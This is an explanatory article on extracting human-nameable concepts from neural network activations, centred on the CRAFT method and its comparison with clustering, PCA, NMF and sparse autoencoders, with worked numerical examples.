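# Concept extraction from neural network activations: CRAFT, dictionary learning and whether the concepts reflect what a model computes

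## What does it mean to split a network's activations into concepts?

Concept extraction methods describe the inside of a trained neural network in terms that people can name. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the label "zebra" or a guess at the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Concept extraction rewrites the numbers at one layer as a combination of a few recurring patterns. A person then looks at the inputs in which a pattern is strong and tries to name it, for example "wheel", "grass" or "stripes". Researchers developed these methods mainly for image classifiers and now use similar ones on language models.

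People want such descriptions because of how engineers make networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A classifier can label every test photograph correctly by relying on something its makers never considered, and the labels alone will not reveal it. A named pattern inside the network helps explain what the classifier relies on only if the rest of the network uses that pattern, which is much harder to establish than the name.

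### Activations, neurons and directions

Each neuron, or unit, in a layer produces one number for a given input. These numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector. A layer with 512 neurons gives a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Many networks also apply an operation called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

To study one layer, researchers split the model in two at that layer. The first part, the encoder g, maps the input x to the activations g(x). The second part, the head h, maps the activations to the output, so the whole model is f(x) = h(g(x)). *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, uses this notation. The head receives information about the input only through g(x), so anything in the input that affects the output must do so through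 the activations. The activations of many inputs, stacked one row per input, form a matrix A.

The obvious way to read g(x) is neuron by neuron, but this works only for some neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and gave seven separate lines of evidence for this. But they also found a neuron in the same network, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity. A high value on such a neuron isn't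 enough to determine which of its meanings applies, and the connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 relations.

A better candidate for the unit of description is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the neurons of a layer. Take a layer with only two neurons. Suppose an extraction method has returned two directions, and a person has named them "wheel", which is (2, 1), and "grass", which is (1, 3). A photograph of a bicycle on a lawn produces the activations (7, 11). Then

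(7, 11) = 2 × (2, 1) + 3 × (1, 3).

The photograph contains two units of "wheel" and three of "grass", and these numbers are its coefficients. The first neuron's value of 7 is made up of 4 from the wheel and 3 from the grass, but nobody could work out that split from the neuron's value alone. For a whole set of images, we can write the same sum as A ≈ UWᵀ, where each row of U holds one image's coefficients and each column of W holds one direction. The set of directions is the dictionary. The equation is approximate because real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a short list of directions rarely reproduces the activations exactly.

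A concept here is a direction that an extraction method returns and that a person tries to name. Calling a direction a concept does not imply that the head responds to it. Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both track a concept and causally affect what the model does. It is also not certain that networks store information along straight lines. The best-known evidence that they do comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". But there are well-documented counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat linear representation as an approximation that holds in some settings.

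The leading explanation for why a network mixes unrelated things in one neuron is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

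Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This interference does little harm if features seldom occur together and the next operation filters out small values. It is even less of a problem in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

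Overlap also makes it harder to recover the concepts from an activation vector. If the two-neuron example had a third direction, "gravel", at (3, 4), then (7, 11) could also be written as 2 × (3, 4) + 1 × (1, 3), which is a good deal of gravel, a little grass and no wheel. That one vector gives no reason to prefer either reading. Extraction methods therefore use many activation vectors at once and add constraints. For instance, they may require that coefficients not be negative or, in the case of sparse autoencoders, that only a few of a very large set of directions be active at a time.

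It is still unclear how far the toy result applies to real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and in late 2026 Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, one on-off neuron must help predict the next word in four equally likely situations, each with a different correct answer. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so training will favour the neuron that fires in two, even without superposition. Mixed responses are a reason to look beyond single neurons whatever their cause.

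### From heatmaps to concepts

Before concept extraction, researchers usually explained an image classifier's decision with a heatmap. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much a slight change to it would change the score for the chosen label. This shows which parts of the image mattered, but not what about them mattered. Fel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50, a standard network, labelled "shovel". A heatmap of the photograph does not explain the mistake. Their method found two influential concepts, which they named "dirt" and "ski pants". Ski pants are common in training photographs of people shovelling snow. The concepts offer a plausible explanation of what the network responded to, but that explanation still needs to be tested.

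People also did badly when they used heatmaps to judge whether a network had relied on a picture or on its caption. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each had relied on the picture or the words. Fifty people judged from heatmaps which of the two had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The caption sat in its own part of the picture, so the task was largely to tell where the important part was, and heatmaps are supposed to show this well.

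Kim and colleagues offered an alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user chooses a concept, such as "striped", and collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The encoder turns both sets into activations, and a linear classifier learns to separate them. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the direction for "striped". The user can then check whether moving an activation slightly in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". In one case, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

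But the procedure will return a direction for any collection of pictures, including a random one. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by relearning each direction, typically 500 times, against fresh random pictures and discarding concepts whose results were inconsistent. Even a direction that passes this test captures whatever sets the examples apart, which may not be what the user meant. For example, when Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by closeness to a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest.

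TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought to propose. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts without labelled examples of them. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions, to capture both textures and whole objects. It resizes every segment to the network's normal input size, runs it through the encoder, and clusters segments with similar activations. It then discards outliers, treats each cluster as a concept, and ranks the concepts with TCAV. For police vans, ACE ranked the tyres and the police lettering high and the asphalt low. For basketball, the top concept was the players' jerseys, which a person listing concepts to test might well have left out. Jerseys ranked above the ball, and when Ghorbani et al. checked 50 training images, they found a jersey in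 48 of them.

Clustering puts each segment into exactly one group, so it cannot represent a mixture such as "two parts wheel, three parts grass". CRAFT and most later methods instead use weighted sums of concepts.

### Recognisable, present, used

An extracted concept can have three properties that are easy to confuse. People may recognise it, the activations may contain it, and the head may use it to produce the output.

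Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts that ACE extracts. They showed 30 participants sets of six image segments and asked them to pick the odd one out. Participants answered correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that humans had labelled by hand. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym. These scores are good, but they would be the same if the network used none of the concepts, because the tests only measure what people recognise in the images.

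Researchers usually test whether a property is present in a network's activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks to classify objects by shape, texture or colour, using pictures where the three varied independently. Training weakened the representation of properties that were irrelevant to the task, but probes could still predict them better than chance. A probe also recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, so a property can be present without the network having learned it.

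To show that a network uses information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this in a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. Such a network keeps one vector for each patch of the image and another, the class token, that gathers information for the final answer. When they copied the class token of a two-object image into the processing of a one-object image at the last layers, the answer changed from one to two, which shows that the network uses the information in the class token at that depth.

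The same experiment shows that information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing objects more than 90% of the time, yet swapping those patches between images left the answer unchanged. Huang and Chang suggest that by then the network has stopped passing information from the patches to the class token. In the middle layers they found the reverse. A probe could barely read the count from some patches, but replacing them changed the answer. The experiment used a single small network on artificial images, with 20 image pairs, so it is enough to refute the inference from "present" to "used" but not to estimate how common the mismatch is.

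In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on ordinary data. Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors; when the models started from random vectors, accuracy fell to just above 60%. This shows that the models did not need tense, but whether they used it is unknown because nobody intervened on it.

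*The Objective Decides* (2026) intervenes on a model that predicts the next state of a physical system. A probe recovered the system's energy almost perfectly from the model's activations, but changing the activations along the energy direction affected the prediction no more than changing them along a random direction. With a different training objective, changing them along the same direction did affect the prediction. Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which the category of a seen object could be read from much of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predicted how people categorised it.

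The two-neuron example shows why. If the head computes its score as three times the first neuron minus the second, the bicycle on the lawn gets 3 × 7 − 11 = 10. Removing the grass leaves 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2), and the score is still 3 × 4 − 2 = 10. Anyone with the dictionary can read the grass coefficient from the activations, but grass has no effect on this head's score.

An extraction method that works from A alone cannot detect whether h uses a direction. Clustering, matrix factorisation and standard sparse autoencoders all fit their directions to the output of g, without using h. For example, reconstructing (7, 11) requires both the grass and wheel directions, whatever h is. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own autoencoder, so they treat a direction's effects on the output as separate evidence to collect afterwards. Fel and colleagues also warn that the concepts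 that make sense to people may not be the ones a model uses to classify.

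## How does CRAFT find concepts in an image classifier?

CRAFT, short for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization, usually builds one dictionary for each label a user wants to explain. For "shovel", the user collects photographs that the network labels "shovel" and cuts them into crops. The encoder turns each crop into a vector of activations, and a factorisation splits these vectors into a short list of directions and their coefficients. To help people read the result, CRAFT can also break an unclear concept into smaller ones and mark where in a photograph a concept appears.

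### Choosing images and cutting crops

CRAFT selects images by the network's own prediction, so the set for a label y is {xᵢ : f(xᵢ) = y}. The set for "shovel" includes photographs of other things that the network misclassified as shovels and excludes photographs of shovels that it classified as something else. Fel and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted to describe the network rather than the people who labelled the data. For example, if a network classifies any snowy driveway as a shovel, keeping only correctly labelled photographs would remove the driveways without shovels, which are the images that reveal the error. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), which applies CRAFT to networks with some of their weights removed, gives the same reason for selecting by prediction. In the original software package, the fitting step takes only images, without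 labels or predictions, so users must select the images themselves.

CRAFT works with pieces of photographs because a whole photograph contains too many things to reveal its parts. Its predecessor, ACE, cut each photograph along the outlines of its regions. This produced irregular shapes, but a network needs a rectangular input, so Ghorbani and colleagues padded each piece with a uniform grey that the network receives as zero. A tyre surrounded by grey is unlike anything in the training data, and its activations may partly reflect the grey or the cut-out outline. ACE also discarded most of its pieces. It cut each of 50 photographs into 15, 50 and 80 segments, about 7,250 in all, sorted them into 25 clusters, and kept only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, or 1,000 at most.

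CRAFT cuts rectangles from images and enlarges them to the network's input size, which leaves no blank areas to fill in. Fel and colleagues argue that these crops also resemble the classifier's training data, because engineers now routinely train classifiers on cropped images. A rectangle around a wheel also includes some road, but CRAFT can represent the crop as a weighted sum of wheel and road concepts.

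Crop size limits which concepts CRAFT can find. The software's default crop is 64 pixels on each side and covers about 8% of the area of a standard 224-by-224-pixel image. A crop of that size can show a wheel or a patch of fur, but not the layout of a whole scene.

### Factorising the activations

The encoder g processes each crop. In a convolutional classifier, a layer produces a grid of positions with the same set of channels at each one. Each channel detects a single pattern across the whole image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, for example, has a 7 × 7 grid and 2,048 channels. CRAFT averages each channel over the grid, which leaves a vector of 2,048 numbers for each crop and discards where in the crop each pattern occurred. These vectors are the rows of A. Their entries must be zero or positive, which ReLU guarantees. In the maintained library's documentation, Fel and colleagues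 warn users to cut the network at a layer that meets this condition.

CRAFT then looks for the matrices U and W that minimise

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entry in U or W.

The double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the difference. With n crops, p channels and r concepts, A is an n × p matrix, U is n × r and W is p × r. The user chooses r, which must be much smaller than n and p. Fel and colleagues used r = 25 in all their experiments, so 25 coefficients replaced each crop's 2,048 channel values.

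A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose four crops produce these activations in a layer with three channels:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Crop 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Crop 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Crop 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Finding U and W together is hard, but finding one while the other is fixed is easy, so solvers start from a guess and update each in turn. Suppose we want two concepts and guess that the first is channel 1 alone, (1, 0, 0), and the second is channel 3 alone, (0, 0, 1). The best coefficients for the four crops are then (4, 0), (0, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 6). These reproduce channels 1 and 3 exactly but give zero for channel 2 in every crop, so the error is ½ (2² + 1² + 2² + 3²) = 9.

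Now keep these coefficients and improve the directions. Channels 1 and 3 already fit. For channel 2 we need a number a for the first concept and a number b for the second, such that

4a = 2, 3b = 1, 2a + 3b = 2 and 2a + 6b = 3.

The values a = ½ and b = ⅓ satisfy all four equations. The directions become (1, ½, 0) and (0, ⅓, 1), and the error falls to zero. To clear the fractions, we can double the first direction and triple the second, then divide their coefficients by the same numbers to keep the product unchanged. The concepts are then (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and the coefficients of the four crops are (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2).

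A person would now look at the crops to name the concepts. If crop 1 shows a wheel and crop 2 shows grass, the obvious names are "wheel" and "grass", and crop 4 holds one unit of wheel and two of grass. The calculation did not use these names or the label of the photographs.

Requiring every entry to be non-negative helps make the result readable. Without this constraint, the directions (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3) would fit the table just as well. Crop 2, which is pure grass, would then be half of the first direction minus half of the second, and it is hard to say what subtracting a direction means for the content of an image. With the constraint, concepts can only add to one another, so each crop is a sum of things that are present in it. Fel and colleagues add that the constraint tends to produce many zeros in both matrices, which leaves fewer concepts to consider for each crop.

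Real activations never fit exactly, and the solver needs many rounds. Each round lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, but the solver can end at a solution that isn't the best one. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Like other methods that work from A alone, this factorisation does not use the head h. *FACE* (2025) adds a penalty that ties the factorisation to the classifier's predictions. CRAFT has no such penalty. After the factorisation, it estimates how much each concept affects the output by randomly scaling the coefficients and computing Sobol indices from how the output varies.

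Once CRAFT has computed W, it can describe an image that was not in the original set. It computes g(x), keeps W fixed, and finds the non-negative coefficients u that minimise ½ ‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖². This is a non-negative least squares problem, which is much easier to solve than the full factorisation because every local minimum is also a global minimum. In the small example, a new image with activations (4, 3, 3) has two units of wheel and one of grass.

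### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Sometimes the crops with the highest coefficients for a concept seem unrelated. Fel and colleagues attribute many of these cases to the choice of layer. The last layer of a classifier has to separate the classes with flat boundaries, and training achieves this partly by pulling the activations of all images of a class towards a common point, which is called neural collapse. In a network that recognises parachutes, crops of the canopy and crops of the harness may therefore produce similar activations near the output, even if their activations were well separated in earlier layers. Factorising these late activations would give one concept that covers both.

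When a concept is unclear, CRAFT splits it into sub-concepts by factorising again at an earlier layer. For concept j, it keeps the crops whose coefficients in column j of U are above that column's 90th percentile, which would be 500 out of 5,000 crops. It passes these crops through g′, the part of the network that ends at the earlier layer, and factorises the resulting activations to get the sub-concepts. The user can repeat this for any sub-concept that is still unclear. In Fel and colleagues' user study, most participants judged that a crop belonged more naturally with its sub-concept than with the parent concept.

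The original choice of images follows the same logic. The network groups photographs at its output by giving them the same label, such as "parachute", and the first factorisation splits that group at an earlier layer. The label can therefore be seen as the top concept in a hierarchy.

The 10% rule does not depend on how common a concept is. If a concept is clearly present in only 2% of the crops, most of those selected may contain just a trace of it, and the second factorisation will partly describe other things. If it is present in 40%, the rule excludes three-quarters of its examples. Also, only the shared crops connect a parent concept to its sub-concepts. The parent and sub-concepts are directions in different layers, with different channels, so the sub-concepts do not add up to the parent, despite the word "decompose".

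The maintained library's documented interface has no function for the recursion, so users have to carry it out themselves. They can select the crops and fit a second dictionary at the earlier layer.

### Finding where a concept is in the image

The coefficients describe how much of a concept an image contains but not where it is. To locate it, Fel and colleagues adapted ordinary heatmap methods, which trace the score for a label back to the pixels. A concept attribution map traces a concept's coefficient back instead, so the map for "grass" highlights the pixels that raise the "grass" coefficient.

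Some heatmap methods need only the coefficient. They hide part of the image, recompute the activations, solve the least squares problem again and record how much the coefficient changed. Others, which are usually faster, need a derivative, the rate at which the coefficient changes as each pixel changes. By the chain rule, this derivative combines the effect of the pixels on the activations with the effect of the activations on the coefficient. Standard software computes the effect of the pixels on the activations by backpropagation, which also computes gradients in training. The effect of the activations on the coefficient is harder to compute because the coefficients are found by a search and have no formula to differentiate.

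The equation UWᵀ = A generally has no exact solution, because 25 directions cannot reach every point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which gives a formula for the coefficients that bring UWᵀ closest to A but allows them to be negative. Take an image with activations (5, 0, 0) and the dictionary from the small example, with wheel at (2, 1, 0) and grass at (0, 1, 3). The pseudo-inverse gives 2.04 units of wheel and −0.20 units of grass, while the non-negative solution is 2 units of wheel and no grass. The derivatives also differ. With the pseudo-inverse, one more unit in channel 3 would raise the grass coefficient by 0.31, whereas the non-negative coefficient would stay at zero after a small change. A map built on the pseudo-inverse would therefore show grass in an image to which CRAFT assigns none.

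Another option, called unrolling, is to treat the solver as a long chain of simple operations and differentiate through all of them. Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* that this requires rewriting the solver so that the software can trace every step, and that the memory needed for backpropagation grows with the number of steps.

CRAFT avoids both by using Blondel and colleagues' framework for implicit differentiation, which differentiates the conditions that the solver's answer satisfies, regardless of how the solver reached it. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes this approach as complementary to unrolling, which differentiates through the solver's steps.

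For non-negative least squares, those equations involve one extra number per coefficient, the slope of the error. It is the rate at which the error would change if that coefficient rose a little. In the example, the best non-negative fit to (5, 0, 0) is (4, 2, 0). The slope for wheel is 0, as it must be for any positive coefficient, since otherwise a small move up or down would improve the fit. The slope for grass is 2. Adding grass would make the fit worse, and a negative amount of grass would improve it, but the constraint forbids that. If ū stands for the list of slopes and a for the activations, the conditions are

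(uWᵀ − a)W − ū = 0, and ū × u = 0 for each concept.

The second condition requires that every concept have either a zero coefficient or a zero slope.

Now let the activations change slightly. The coefficients and slopes have to change in such a way that both conditions still hold. Grass has a slope of 2, so its coefficient must stay at zero. Wheel has a coefficient of 2, so its slope must stay at zero, which gives

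change in wheel = (2 × change in channel 1 + 1 × change in channel 2) / 5.

If channel 1 rises from 5 to 5.1, the wheel coefficient rises from 2 to 2.04. Solving the problem again from scratch gives the same coefficient. We can calculate this change without knowing which solver found the original answer.

The implicit function theorem makes this general. Write F(z, a) = 0 for the whole set of conditions, where z contains the coefficients and slopes. Let ∂₁F be the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to z, and ∂₂F the matrix with respect to a. Since F must stay at zero when a changes,

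dz/da = −(∂₁F)⁻¹ ∂₂F.

The implicit function theorem requires F to be smooth and ∂₁F to be invertible. Fel and colleagues write the formula for the full factorisation, where both U and W can change, but ∂₁F is not invertible in that case. Multiplying a column of W by any positive number and dividing the matching column of U by the same number leaves the product unchanged, so the solutions form a continuous family. The attribution maps avoid this problem because they keep W fixed. They require only that the concept directions be linearly independent and that no concept have both a zero coefficient and a zero slope. When both are zero, the coefficient has a kink and therefore no single derivative.

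Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver because the popular one in scikit-learn does not return the slopes. Their solver keeps two copies of each matrix, one that fits the data freely and one that cannot contain negative numbers, and gradually forces them to match. It starts from scikit-learn's solution to save time. Inverting ∂₁F would take too much computation, so they solve the corresponding system of linear equations step by step. They then run backpropagation once per concept. With 25 concepts and about 150,000 colour values in a standard input image, this takes far less computation than working forward from each value in turn.

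This calculation does not use the head h. A concept attribution map shows which pixels raise a concept's coefficient, and it would look the same if the head's output did not depend on that concept. An explanation of a decision therefore needs both the map and the importance score.

### The astronaut and the shovel

To explain why ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut "shovel", CRAFT expresses the photograph's activations in terms of the dictionary for "shovel", ranks the concepts by importance and maps the top two, "dirt" and "ski pants", to parts of the picture. Fel and colleagues conclude that the network treated the astronaut's trousers as ski pants.

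The importance ranking comes from changing the coefficients and running the head on the result, which gives evidence that these two directions affect the score. The name "ski pants", however, rests on what people saw in a set of crops. The dictionary was learned from images that the network labels "shovel", and Fel and colleagues suppose that the network probably never saw an astronaut's trousers in training, so the dictionary is unlikely to have a direction for them. Non-negative least squares still has to describe the photograph with the directions available, and "ski pants" may just be the nearest one. The reconstruction error for this photograph would show roughly how good the match is. A more direct test would be to show the network people in ski trousers without a shovel and count how often it answers "shovel".

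CRAFT also found unexpected concepts in a network that reads the colour of railway signals, as Fel (2025) reports in *Sparks of Explainability*. For red and orange signals, the top concepts showed the signal itself. For white signals, the top concept was a slanted distortion at the image borders, which is unrelated to railways and probably reflects how the dataset was made. Earlier heatmaps had also highlighted the edges of the frame, but Fel reached this conclusion by inspecting the concepts and did not test it by removing the distortion. He also found concepts that contributed to the scores but were never the most important for any signal, and suggested that heatmaps may hide such shortcuts by drawing attention to the strongest region.

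### Limits that the method's authors acknowledge

Fel and colleagues warn that another run may produce a different dictionary, since nothing guarantees that the factorisation has a unique solution.

Fel and colleagues also concede that some concepts are hard to name. A person naming an ambiguous set of crops may choose the word that fits what they already believe about the network. In an example from *Cluster Paths* (2025), CRAFT's top concepts for "bald" in a network trained on photographs of celebrities were yellow walls and dark backgrounds. These crops are easy to describe, but it is much harder to decide whether the concept is the colour of the wall, the lighting or a type of event where bald men are often photographed. Fel and colleagues supplement the crops with synthetic images, which they adjust until the activations point in the concept's direction, and they suggest that captioning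 software could help to describe the crops. They know of no mathematical measure of how well people understand a concept, so comparing methods on this requires experiments with people.

Finally, the factorisation needs many images. In the instructions for their package, Fel and colleagues recommend at least 500 per class, ten times as many as ACE used. This rules out some uses where data are scarce, such as in the study of rare diseases. Cutting more crops from the same few photographs adds rows to A but only partly helps, because crops from one photograph share its lighting and background, which the factorisation may return as concepts.

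## How do the other ways of building a concept dictionary differ?

CRAFT allows no negative numbers in its directions or coefficients. Other methods follow different rules, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main ones all look for matrices U and W that minimise the same error,

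‖A − UWᵀ‖².

They differ in what they allow U and W to contain.

| Method | Constraint | Resulting concepts |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | One typical activation vector per group of inputs |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | WᵀW = I, so the directions are perpendicular and have length 1 | The directions in which activations vary most |
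| NMF (ICE and CRAFT) | No negative entries in U or W | Parts that add up to the whole |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U from A, and each row has at most K non-zero entries | A few active concepts from a dictionary that is usually very large |

ICE is another method for image classifiers; unlike CRAFT, it factorises the activations at each position in the image separately.

In his thesis, Fel points out that only the step from coefficients to activations has to be linear, so the step from activations to coefficients can be as complicated as the method requires.

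### What each constraint does to the concepts

The four crops from the NMF example show the differences. Their activations were (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3), (2, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 6), and NMF rebuilt them exactly as combinations of "wheel" (2, 1, 0) and "grass" (0, 1, 3).

The best K-means solution with two clusters leaves crop 1 on its own and represents the other three by their average, (1⅓, 2, 4), which combines two-thirds of a unit of wheel with one and a third units of grass. Crop 2 contains only grass, but it gets the same description as two crops that contain a wheel. The squared error is about 10.7, compared with zero for NMF. K-means also cannot represent how much of a concept is present, because the coefficient is always 1, whether the wheel is prominent or barely visible. Its advantage is that every rebuilt activation vector is an average of real ones, so the head of the network receives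 something close to what it normally processes.

PCA rebuilds the four crops exactly, but its directions are hard to name. PCA usually subtracts the average activation first, but without that step its directions here are roughly (0.41, 0.47, 0.79) and (0.81, 0.22, −0.55). All four crops contain a lot of the first direction, and the second contrasts wheel with grass. The grass-only crop becomes 2.8 units of the first direction minus 1.4 units of the second.

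Fel and colleagues describe two further problems with PCA. It finds the directions along which activations vary most, so it can miss whatever all the images share. If every photograph in the "dog" set shows a dog's head, the head contributes little variance, and PCA may not return a direction for it. PCA can also rebuild activations with negative values at a layer where ReLU has removed all of them, which gives the later layers an input they never receive in normal use.

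NMF lies between the two because it can add concepts together but not subtract them. Its directions don't have to be perpendicular, so they can overlap, as superposition would require.

### K-means, PCA and NMF on real networks

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, using ten ImageNet classes. They report 16,000 images per class. ImageNet has only about 1,300 photographs of a typical class, so many of these were probably crops. For ResNet50 they found the following, where lower is better in every column except the share of zeros:

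| | Relative error | Share of zeros in U | Instability | Change in distribution | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

PCA was bound to have the lowest error, because no other set of the same number of directions can achieve a smaller squared error (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem). NMF's relative error is only 0.02 or 0.03 higher on all three networks, so ruling out negative numbers adds little error.

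All three methods leave much of the activations unexplained, but it is unclear how much because neither the paper nor the matching section of Fel's thesis defines relative error. It usually means the length of the error divided by the length of the original, ‖A − UWᵀ‖ / ‖A‖. If the published figures use this definition, squaring them gives the unexplained share of the activations' squared length, which is 29% for PCA, 32% for NMF and 44% for K-means. If they are already ratios of squared lengths, the shares are 54%, 57% and 66%. Either set of shares may make the methods look better than they are. Pooled activations after ReLU are never negative, so they tend to have a large average in common, and a single constant vector would already account for part of their squared length.

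The sparsity figures appear to be shares of zero coefficients, although the text describes them as shares of non-zero ones. K-means, which has one non-zero coefficient per input, scores 0.95, while PCA, which has almost no zeros, scores 0.00. The K-means score then implies a dictionary of about 20 concepts. NMF's score of 0.44 on ResNet50 implies that a typical input contains about 11 of them, which is a long list for a person to read. On EfficientNetV2, its score of 0.68 implies six or seven.

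Fel and colleagues tested stability by extracting concepts from different subsets of the images, pairing the most similar directions and measuring the angles between them. K-means and NMF scored as much more stable than PCA. Part of that gap may come from the measure, because two directions without negative entries cannot be more than 90 degrees apart, and directions that share a large average component will be closer still.

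Of the last two columns, one shows how much the overall distribution of the rebuilt activations differs from that of the originals, and the other shows how far a typical rebuilt vector lies from real ones. For ResNet50, NMF tied with K-means on both measures, while PCA preserved the distribution slightly better. Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF offers the best compromise and used it for the rest of their work. They did not include sparse autoencoders in this comparison, but they trained one with just ten concepts to illustrate the class "rabbit". Researchers now use much larger autoencoders.

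### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate list of numbers. Here the input is an activation vector a from the model under study, and the intermediate list contains the coefficients u. The autoencoder has an encoder of its own, separate from the model's encoder g, and a decoder. With p channels in the layer and r concepts in the dictionary, they compute

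u = σ(aE + b) and â = uWᵀ + c.

The p × r matrix E and the list b belong to the autoencoder's encoder. For each concept, it takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and applies a simple function σ, such as ReLU. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its direction, a column of W, and adds the results to a constant vector c. The output â is the rebuilt activation vector. Training starts from initial guesses for E, b, W and c and adjusts all of them by backpropagation to reduce

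‖a − â‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uᵣ),

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the number λ sets how much it counts.

The penalty is necessary because the dictionary is normally larger than the layer. With twice as many concepts as neurons, the autoencoder could give each neuron two concepts, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. It would then rebuild every activation perfectly but reveal nothing that the neurons did not already show. Penalising the coefficients pushes training towards directions that describe each input with few concepts. The length of the directions must also be limited, usually to 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions very long and the coefficients very small.

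The penalty also affects which concepts an autoencoder uses to describe an ambiguous activation. In the earlier two-neuron example, (7, 11) could be two units of wheel and three of grass, or two of gravel and one of grass. Once all three directions are rescaled to length 1, the coefficients add up to about 13.96 for wheel and grass and 13.16 for gravel and grass. The penalty favours gravel and grass because their total is smaller, even if the photograph shows a bicycle on a lawn. A real autoencoder also learns its directions from millions of other activations, which may prevent it from learning a spurious "gravel" direction, but if it does learn one, the penalty has the same effect.

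The L1 penalty also makes the coefficients too small. If a single direction of length 1 fits an activation exactly with coefficient v, the total loss is lowest at v − λ/2, because reducing the coefficient slightly lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. Two common designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the others to zero, without using a penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and its penalty counts the non-zero coefficients instead of adding up their sizes. This count changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative and training needs an approximate one.

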